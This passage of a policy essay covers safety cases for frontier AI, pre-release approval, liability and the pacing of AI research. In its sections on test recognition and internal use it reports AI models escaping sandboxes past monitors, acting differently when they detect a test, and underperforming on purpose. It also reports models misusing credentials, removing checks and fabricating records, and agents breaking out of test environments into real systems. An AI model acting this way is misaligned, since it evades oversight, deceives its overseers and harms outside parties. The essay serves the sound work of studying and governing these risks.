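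The evidence in a safety case can include test results, expert judgements, forecasts, mathematical proofs and records of how the company makes decisions. It is good practice to start writing the safety case while designing the system and to keep updating it afterwards. For instance, a developer that estimated its model would refuse 99% of dangerous requests should measure the rate among real customers and revise the safety case if the rate is lower.

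### A worked example: biological weapons

Suppose a developer writes a safety case to show that a model does not substantially increase a novice's chance of making and releasing a biological weapon, compared with using textbooks and a search engine. The safety case covers one version of the model, running on the developer's own servers, for six months.

The developer's first option, an inability argument, has become harder to support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested more than 30 frontier models. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported AISI's finding that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. A novice with an expert adviser may still fail in the laboratory, so the finding does not prove that models give serious help. But the developer could no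 longer rely on gaps in the model's knowledge, and would need trials in which novices with access to the model failed at realistic laboratory work.

It could argue instead that people who want such help cannot get it. That argument holds only if four sub-claims are all true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the kinds of help that matter | Interviews with weapons specialists; trials showing where novices get stuck | A specialist describes a workable route that relies on help the developer overlooked |
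| A determined customer cannot get that help from the hosted model | Attempts by outside experts to get past the safeguards, with as much time and money as a real attacker might have | A tester obtains correct and complete instructions for a difficult step |
| Nobody can steal the parameters | Break-in attempts by security testers; an audit of which employees have access | A tester or a real intruder copies them |
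| The test results apply to the model that customers use | Version records; repeat tests after each update; measurements from real use | An update weakens the refusals, or the model behaves differently outside tests |

A developer that writes down in advance which findings would defeat its case will have a harder time explaining them away later. Reviewers will also know where to challenge the case.

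Identifying which kinds of help matter is difficult because much of what a weapon maker needs is ordinary laboratory advice, such as why a culture keeps dying. In a 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI's risks. They also reported that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

The evidence against the claim about determined customers is stronger. AISI's red-teamers found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested by December 2025. According to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Several hours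 of expert work would stop a casual user but probably not a patient group. Unless its safeguards had become much stronger since then, the developer would have to replace "cannot" with a weaker claim. It might say that an attacker would need so many hours that the company would notice and close the account, but it would then need evidence that it does notice such attacks.

Even a perfect test result can't rule out successful attacks. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If real attackers made 5,000 attempts a year, that result would still be compatible with five successes a year. No practical series of tests could show directly that a risk is as low as one in ten million. The developer would have to combine the test result with estimates of how many people would try and how many of them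 could manage the laboratory work, and each estimate would need its own evidence.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims. Because all four must be true, it should be less sure of the conclusion. If they are independent, meaning that the truth of one gives no information about the others, the probability that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

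The sub-claims may well be related. For example, a company with careless security may be careless about version records too. Even so, the developer can be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. Each of the four sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%. It reaches 20% only if no two can be false together. If the sub-claims are either all true or all false, the developer can be 95% sure of the conclusion.

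Adding more necessary sub-claims lowers confidence further. If the developer is 95% sure of each of ten sub-claims, it can be about 60% sure of all ten if they are independent, and possibly only 50% sure if they are not. To be at least 95% sure of four sub-claims together, however they are related, it would need to be 98.75% sure of each. The developer also can't be more sure of the conclusion than it is of the weakest sub-claim. If it is 99% sure of three sub-claims but only 70% sure that it has identified the right kinds of help, it can be at most 70% sure of the conclusion, however much it improves the other three.

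Suppose an AI system has two safety filters that each stop 90% of attacks, and an attacker has to beat both. If the filters fail independently, together they stop 99%. But if both rely on the same list of dangerous topics, one cleverly worded question might get past both, and the second filter would add nothing. A developer that claims credit for several layers of protection therefore needs evidence that those layers do not share a weakness.

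An 81% chance that the argument is sound does not mean a 19% chance of a biological attack, because even if a sub-claim were false, an attack would still require someone with the intent and skill to succeed. The percentages are also judgements, and they leave out the possibility that the developer forgot a necessary sub-claim. They are still useful for showing where more work would raise confidence the most.

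### What happened in other industries

Safety regulators once relied mainly on design rules. An inspector could check the thickness of a pipe or the position of a valve, and a company that followed every rule had done its duty. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led engineers to question this approach, because it gave companies little reason to think about the safety of the whole system. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and British law has required one since the early 1990s. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways also use safety cases, as do armed forces and makers of self-driving cars.

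There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Their effect is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare, and companies that write good safety cases may be careful anyway. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but critics say they can create false confidence.

The standard warning about safety cases is Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser endorsed the work without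 checking it properly.

The Nimrod failure illustrates a common criticism, that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has suggested that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. A developer can do some of this in a safety case by naming the findings that would defeat each sub-claim and paying people to look for them. Buhl and colleagues would also separate the staff who write the safety case from those who review it and those who try to break it.

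Outsiders have less reason to protect the launch date. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its specific claims, such as that its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo Research, the evaluation company where Hobbhahn works, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Written claims give such evaluators something specific to test, but they still depend on the developer for access and can do little if it releases the model despite their objections.

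Another complaint is that safety cases grow too long for anyone to check. A company can hide a bad assumption in hundreds of pages of test results, and a busy reviewer may check the formatting more carefully than the logic. One remedy is a short summary that lists every claim the argument depends on, with the full evidence attached. Reviewers can then concentrate on the doubtful claims and repeat a sample of the tests. Standard templates also help, although they make it easier to fill in boxes without thinking.

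A safety case without numbers can hide a weak claim, because phrases like "strong evidence" and "robust safeguards" could describe a claim that is 70% likely to be true or one that is 99% likely. But a confident-looking probability may be little more than a guess. A developer could give a range for each sub-claim and explain how it arrived at that range. Reviewers who disagreed with a range would then at least know which evidence to dispute.

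### When a model recognises the test

Much of the evidence for a frontier model's safety comes from its behaviour in tests, which is useful only if the model behaves similarly afterwards. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a frontier model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

Developers partly guard against bad behaviour by having one AI model watch another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

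In one experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the weakest sandbox Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all episodes.

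The choice between those figures for a safety case depends on whether the model would keep refusing in real use. In one test before release, the same model considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result, but a developer that wanted to count the refusals as protection would have to rule out that the model refused because it suspected a test. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

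In a November 2026 study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared six models' results on a test of whether models respect warnings with the same models' behaviour in similar real programming work. Surprisingly, the models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their reasoning referred to being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

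The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the researchers wanted it to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought they were checking whether it would resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The study covered only six models, and its test cases could be matched only roughly to real ones.

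Developers making a safety case cannot correct for models recognizing tests by assuming that models always look safer in tests than they are, because the error can run in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores helped to rank the models. But a ranking is not enough for most safety cases, because the top-ranked model can still fail too often. If the objective is an absolute level of risk, a developer has to know how often its own model will fail.

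A related problem for inability arguments is that a model might hide what it can do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) says that, at the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could underperform on purpose when told to, but had no evidence of them doing it unprompted. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have since found examples of deliberate underperformance. If a model did this in a test of biological knowledge, a low score would not show that it lacked the ability.

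Developers can rely less on the model's good behaviour. In the biological weapons example, the security of the parameters does not depend on whether the model believes it is being tested. Neither does a simple filter that scans customers' messages for dangerous requests, and testers can attack that filter directly. The model's own refusals are less reliable evidence because they may depend on that belief. For tests of ability, Karnofsky recommends that experienced researchers try hard to get a model's best performance, which may include training it further for the task. This makes hidden ability less likely, though researchers cannot be sure they have found everything.

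Real use provides better evidence of how a model normally behaves, but collecting it carries some risk. A company can start with internal use or a limited release and measure what happens. But its researchers use a model differently from the public, and a rare failure might not appear for months. Replaying real conversations with simulated responses is safer, but a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulation.

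OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations where its models misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI wants such searches to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The searches are very good at disproving a claim of safety. A search that finds nothing supports the claim only if the agents could have found a fault had there been one, so a developer should first plant known faults and measure how many the agents catch.

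Another response is to narrow what the safety case covers. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of general release. A company unsure about its biological safeguards could offer advanced laboratory help only to institutions it has vetted. OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next, so each safety case should also expire when the model changes substantially.

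None of these methods solves the underlying problem. AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a November 2026 letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### Who has to accept the safety case

A company that writes a safety case for its own use chooses the objective, appoints the reviewers and makes the final decision. The exercise can still be valuable, because it brings scattered evidence together and may show senior managers that the launch depends on an untested assumption. But if the managers decide that 81% confidence is enough, nobody can overrule them. OpenAI describes safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as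 rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Companies currently make most of the judgements themselves. Inc. Russia, summarising AISI's letter, reported that developers decide how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their limits. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of safety evidence before release, independent verification and a power to halt a model. It also noted that AISI is not a regulator and so relies on companies' cooperation to see models before release.

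When a regulator must accept the safety case, as with an oil platform, it usually sets the objective and can reject a weak argument. The developer chooses its own methods, which suits a field where today's best safeguard may be obsolete next year. Detailed rules are easier for the public to scrutinise and usually cheaper to follow, but officials can't write them until they know which precautions work. Safety cases give reviewers more discretion, which leaves more room for inconsistency or favouritism. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI better overall, because the technology changes quickly and a few wealthy companies can afford the work. They would add specific rules for dangers that experts understand well.

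A government could also require companies to submit safety cases without giving itself a veto over launches. After an accident, a court could compare what the company wrote with what the company knew at the time. Managers might therefore hesitate to sign a safety case they expected to have to defend there.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company shared with members of Congress in autumn 2026, puts more of the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. If neither side could show how dangerous a model was, the company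 could release it.

If a rule required an adequate safety case, the same uncertainty would keep the model off the market. Buhl and colleagues accept that consequence for sufficiently advanced systems, which they say developers should not deploy until someone can show with reasonable confidence that the risk is acceptable. If AISI is right about current safety techniques, a regulator applying the rule strictly might have to refuse every substantially more capable model until the science improved, and nobody knows how long that would take.

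## The case against approval before release

One reason opponents of approval give for not creating a power to refuse release is that companies could be left waiting indefinitely. Their case became more urgent in May 2026, while the White House was considering mandatory approval. According to the advocacy group Encode, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett suggested that companies might have to wait until models were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

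### Proof that nobody can supply

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that safety of that kind may be impossible to prove. Like Carpenter and Ezell, Lyons thinks drug approval is a poor model for AI, because nobody can put a number on many of AI's dangers. He adds that developers cannot predict or eliminate even their own models' false statements, so a government certificate would give the public a false sense of security.

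Supporters of approval can accept most of this and still want a regulator to test for a few named dangers, as Amodei does. Developers also have the same gaps in their knowledge as regulators. Lyons, who praises Anthropic for withholding Mythos, trusts developers to police themselves because they know their models best. That argument is weaker if developers can't predict how their models will fail, because a company then has as little evidence for releasing a model as a regulator has for refusing it.

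How much a test can reveal about a particular danger is a factual question that better science could answer, but who should bear the burden in the meantime depends on people's values. Some people would rather give up certain benefits than accept a small chance of disaster, and others would not.

### Delay

The FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI companies often develop models in months. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues from this contrast that approval would discourage experiments. He also thinks approval would do little for security, because criminals already exploit insecure code without advanced AI, and determined attackers could use foreign models, including open-weight ones that no American regulator can withdraw. He adds that a model that finds flaws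 can help the software's owners fix them.

The 2026 proposals that specify a review period allow about a month. A fixed wait of that length would delay each release but wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent. If a company finishes a model every three months and each one waits 30 days, customers get each model a month later, but they still get a new one every three months. Progress slows if the queue of models awaiting review keeps growing, or if the company needs to learn from one release before it can build the next. Reviewing every small update would be worse, because companies might save up their improvements for one large release that is harder to test.

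Some defenders can get access to a model before its general release. Anthropic gave Amazon, Google and other companies access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. Whether a delay helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly software owners fix their systems and how soon a comparable model appears elsewhere. Both could differ between models, so a single waiting period may be too long for some and too short for others.

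### Small companies

Review costs weigh most on small companies. A $10 million review would equal 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $100 million. Lyons says economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, because established companies often benefit from rules that keep competitors out. Licensing can also make products more alike, which leaves companies fewer ways to compete.

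Supporters reply that a company able to pay for frontier training can also pay for a review, and that thresholds like Anthropic's would exempt most other companies. The disagreement is mainly factual and depends on how much reviews turn out to cost. The delay may matter more than the fee, because a start-up with one product and little cash can run out of money while it waits for approval.

### Power over companies and speech

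Castro's deeper worry is that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which might have gone very differently if the government could have delayed all the company's new models. In the invented example from the first section, where a release was worth $50 million a week, officials could cost a company $200 million by taking four extra weeks to decide. They wouldn't have to prove anything in court, or even admit that the delay was deliberate.

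Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how the conditions for approval might change. One administration could ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one could ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He notes that China's algorithm registration began as a light requirement and became licensing.

Supporters of approval can answer that officials already have this kind of power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's interventions in 2026 amounted to licensing, even though its executive order disclaimed any intent to license. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the libertarian side. He dislikes FDA-style approval but concedes that a process set up by Congress would provide public reasons, appeals and oversight, which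 informal pressure lacks.

That reply is strong if a law would replace the informal pressure. If officials kept their other tools, approval would give them one more. How often they would abuse it is a factual question, but people who agreed on the answer could still disagree about whether to fear a reckless company more than a vindictive government.

### A voluntary alternative

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, propose a review that needs no new law. Two or three weeks before general release, companies would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, any model with substantially new abilities. If CAISI found a serious cyber danger, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. CISA's director would decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, an existing federal fund could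 pay for vulnerability checks, threat detection and network protection at public bodies and private companies.

Developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the small businesses, charities and local governments that may have to defend themselves against it, and the proposal addresses this gap. AISI found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. Castro also wants the government to work with developers this way, and would give CAISI more money for testing.

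Ball and Frazier expect companies to agree to a short test because refusing one could lead to headlines blaming them for cyberattacks. But a company that cares little about its reputation could still refuse, and CAISI could not stop a company from releasing a model after seeing alarming results. The plan is also much better suited to defending against cyberattacks than biological weapons, since a few weeks of emergency funding can fix some computers but can't make a population immune.

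Ball and Frazier also tell companies that cooperating is the best way to avoid mandatory review, so their plan relies partly on the threat of the policy they oppose. The Cato Institute warns that even voluntary government standards can become mandatory in effect when public buyers, courts and business partners start to expect them.

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Lyons would also rely on lawsuits, which make companies pay for harm and gradually reveal which uses of AI are dangerous. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) analyses when lawsuits work better than safety rules set in advance. He compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

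**Knowledge.** Liability works better than prior approval when companies understand the risks better than officials do, because the companies can choose the most effective precautions. Frontier developers know their own models best. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a "technical deficit" among legislators and regulators, who struggle to turn legal duties into technical requirements quickly. But governments may know more about who would misuse a model, since they have secret intelligence on terrorists and foreign hackers. This argument for liability is therefore stronger for ordinary product faults than for threats to national security, where knowledge is more evenly divided.

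**Ability to pay.** Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay for all the damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only 1% of its assets, or $500 million. Liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than $500 million on removing the risk, although society would gain from spending up to $5 billion.

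Insurance can help, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Governments would have to make insurance compulsory, so that the company paid for the risk in advance through its premiums. Research on environmental damage has found strong evidence of this problem and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

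To sue a developer successfully, victims must discover which model an attacker used and show that it made a difference. This is difficult if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private computers, because the developer has no record of what happened. Some proposals would make successful lawsuits even less likely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers from compensation claims over users' misuse if they join a private oversight scheme. The overseers would then have to replace the pressure that such lawsuits put on developers.

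Courts spend money only on cases that people bring, whereas a regulator has to review harmless models too. This difference in running costs favours liability, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so reviewers' salaries would probably cost much less than the delays to releases.

These points mostly favour liability for everyday harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice. But the limits on what companies can pay and the difficulty of suing them favour setting rules in advance for catastrophes. Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and liability deters too weakly.

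Opponents of approval can accept all of this, because compulsory insurance, required tests and security standards are also rules set in advance, and none of them lets an official veto a release. Supporters therefore need a further argument for the veto.

### Testing, approval and liability in one model

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles compared these policies in a mathematical model, and two versions of their paper reach opposite conclusions about approval. In both versions, one developer sells an algorithm to *N* identical households. Using it may harm everyone, including the developer, and nobody knows at first by how much. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a few users. In the second period, it decides whether to release or withdraw the algorithm.

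The developer is a monopolist that captures users' whole benefit as revenue but bears only its own share of the harm. If revenue is *u* and the harm to each person is *h*, the developer gains from release when *u* > *h*, but society gains only when *u* > (*N* + 1)*h*, where *N* is the number of people other than the developer.

Suppose there are nine households, and release would earn $100 million. Release has a 50% chance of doing $60 million of harm to each of the ten parties (the households and the developer) and a 50% chance of doing none. The expected harm is 0.5 × 10 × $60 million = $300 million, so society would want a test first. The table uses these invented numbers to show what the developer would do and its gain or loss from releasing, in millions of dollars.

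| Policy | Before a test | After a test finds the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Releases: 100 − 30 = 70 | Releases: 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Unlimited liability | Tests, since release would bring 100 − 30 − 270 = −200 | Withdraws: 100 − 60 − 540 = −500 |
| Liability up to revenue | Releases: 100 − 30 − 50 = 20 | Withdraws: 100 − 60 − 100 = −60 |
| Mandatory testing only | Must test | Releases: 40 |
| Mandatory testing and liability up to revenue | Must test | Withdraws: −60 |
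| Mandatory testing and approval | Must test | The regulator blocks release |

The earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), also lets the developer choose how novel to make the algorithm. More novelty brings more benefit but also more uncertainty about harm. In this model, approval falls short even when the regulator also controls testing. The regulator can block the worst algorithms, but the developer still ignores most of the harm from those that pass, so it designs an algorithm that is too risky.

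Mandatory testing alone also fails, because the developer may release an algorithm it knows is harmful. Combining testing with capped liability produces the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile, though safe algorithms go through unnecessary tests. Opponents of approval could welcome this combination, since developers would not need anyone's permission to release.

The later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), assumes that developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance of harm at 10% and the regulator puts it at 50%. Even with unlimited liability, the developer expects a cost of only 0.1 × $600 million = $60 million, so it releases the algorithm untested. The regulator could correct for this with a tax if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would pretend to be more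 worried to pay less. Mandatory testing followed by approval doesn't require the regulator to know the developer's beliefs, and in this version it produces the best outcome.

This is the further argument supporters of a veto need, but it depends on two assumptions. The main model in the 2026 paper starts with an algorithm that already exists, so it leaves out the choice of novelty that made approval fail before. It also evaluates outcomes using the regulator's beliefs. If the true chance of harm in the example were 5%, the expected harm would be $30 million, and immediate release would be better for society than a test. The regulator would still require the test, and that would be the right decision by the model's standard.

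Guerreiro and colleagues warn that large companies may capture the regulator. They also say liability works well when developers know much more than officials and the two sides mostly agree about the risks. Whether developers or officials estimate the risks more accurately is a factual question. Until it is answered, someone has to decide whose estimate counts, and an elected government has a claim to make that decision even when it may be wrong.

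### Would approval violate the First Amendment?

The legal argument against approval is that releasing a model is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. On this argument, a licence requirement is a prior restraint (a government restriction on speech before it happens) that the government could not justify. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine each step and conclude that a carefully written approval law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

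Mark and Scher think courts would treat different parts of a model differently. Engineers write training algorithms and discuss them with one another, so the algorithms are probably speech. A federal court took this view of an encryption program in the 1990s, after its author, Daniel Bernstein, objected to needing a licence to publish it, though the case does not bind other courts. A model's parameters are machine instructions that people cannot read, so Mark and Scher expect that they would not be protected as speech.

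Whether the text a model produces is protected speech is more contentious. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises an early ruling that doubted whether such text is speech, and warns that without protection the government could dictate what models say. Scholars who consider it speech disagree about whose speech it is. Salib, who argues that it is not protected, notes that some attribute it to the programmers, while others think existing law does not rule out rights for the AI itself. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the user's speech. On that view, an opponent of approval could compare blocking a model to closing a printing press. A supporter could reply that users remain free to say the same things by other means.

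If release is speech, an outright ban would be very hard to defend. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Few predictions about an unreleased model could meet that standard. Courts treat licensing more leniently, provided that the law includes four safeguards.

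| Safeguard | What it would mean for model approval |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | Published grounds for refusal, so that officials cannot invent new ones |
| A prompt decision | A short deadline for each review |
| Review by a court | A quick way to challenge a refusal |
| Burden of proof on the government | The agency must justify a refusal |

The burden of proof is a problem for supporters of safety cases, who would put it on the developer. A law could require the developer to hand over its evidence and the agency to prove in court that the evidence is inadequate. But the agency might lose if nobody could tell how dangerous the model was, which is when supporters most want its release delayed. Anthropic's draft bill fits the safeguards better than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does, because it makes the government persuade a judge.

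The safeguards are unnecessary if a rule is content-neutral, meaning that it doesn't single out particular topics or views. A test of whether a model tries to escape control might qualify because it concerns what the model does, but a test for weapon instructions probably would not. If a rule isn't content-neutral, the government would have to show that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest.

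Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Judges might find loss of control too speculative. A law limited to a short list of catastrophic harms would be easier to defend and would give officials less room to interfere with other speech.

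The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or AI-generated text is speech, so much of this is prediction. Avoiding approval would not remove the uncertainty, because laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may face similar challenges, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. People also disagree about values, since some would accept limits on speech to prevent an unproven catastrophe and others would demand much stronger evidence.

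Congress would have to create the approval power. Ball and Frazier find no existing law that clearly lets the president impose mandatory reviews, and Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about broad regulation of models' abilities. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance.

The agency would then need to write detailed rules. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment often takes another 60, and review of the final version can take 90 more. Together that is about eight months, not counting the time to write the rules and answer the comments. Congress could let the agency skip some of these steps, but those steps also let outsiders object to the kind of arbitrary rule that opponents fear.

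## The case that release is the wrong point to restrain

Even if Congress created a power to refuse releases and an agency finished its rules, officials would not use that power until a company asked to release a model. Some researchers think that is too late. By then the model may have been running on the company's servers for months. In that time someone could steal it, it could break out of a test, or its developer could use it to build a more capable successor.

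A thief needs only a copy of a model's parameters, which exist as soon as training ends, and a regulator that later refused to approve the model could not get the copy back. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast transcript from a careers nonprofit, calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing parameters from American companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, says the companies are far from able to keep out a hostile state.

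Models have also caused harm during tests. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the agents took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that they followed almost the same path as an attempted AI takeover would, though they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. In another cybersecurity test, Claude left a supposedly sealed environment and got into the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. A release condition cannot prevent such accidents, because developers have to run a model to test it. A condition that requires more tests may give models more chances to escape, unless the developer improves containment first.

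### How an unreleased model speeds up the next one

Once training ends, a developer's staff can give the new model research work. It writes code for experiments, runs them, analyses the results and helps prepare data for the next model. Researchers can then try more ideas each week and keep those that work, so the next model arrives sooner. Staff give that model a larger share of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that each round also leaves people less time to check a model before it helps build another. At the extreme, which Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), models would build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

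The best evidence about the process comes from 11 weeks that METR's researchers spent examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The models responsible were internal and unavailable to customers, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October.

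These estimates are uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on the researchers' judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by treating the improvement from Mythos's unusually large training run as a one-off jump. Most of the test tasks had clear answers, and messier work may have sped up less. But even at 1.4 times the old pace, a company would make almost 17 months of progress in a year.

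A condition on release does not restrict this research. If a regulator delayed a model's release by eight weeks while its developer worked at twice the old pace, the developer would make progress that used to take 16 weeks. The delay could also speed up the research, because chips reserved for serving the new model to customers would be free for experiments.

Release conditions still matter for other dangers. A would-be terrorist without a stolen copy cannot use a model until its developer offers it to someone, and a company that could not sell new models for long enough would struggle to pay for research. The argument about internal use is strongest for loss of control and accelerating research, and weakest for misuse by customers.

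### Limiting the computing power used for research

One response is to move the safety case earlier, so that a developer must justify training and internal use as well as release. The AI Futures Project once considered a version of this the best option if governments could run it well. Under its August 2026 proposal, outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum. The project has since argued against this approach in the post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland (2026) confirms in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group prefers to cap the computing power used for AI research.

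The August proposal already contained much of the case against relying on safety cases. In its illustration, three companies would each be allowed a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Over 18 months, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%,

because there are 3 × 18 = 54 company-months. That is an alarming limit, although the project supposed that the risk without any slowdown would be 75%. If the assessors were too optimistic and the true monthly risk was 3%, the total would be about 81%. Lifland thinks that disputed judgements are unavoidable with the present science of risk assessment.

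Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, a hostile government might press for high ones, and bias in the assessors' judgement would be hard to prove. The project also worried that companies would focus on keeping risk low over the next few months and neglect research on making much more capable systems safe, which might take years.

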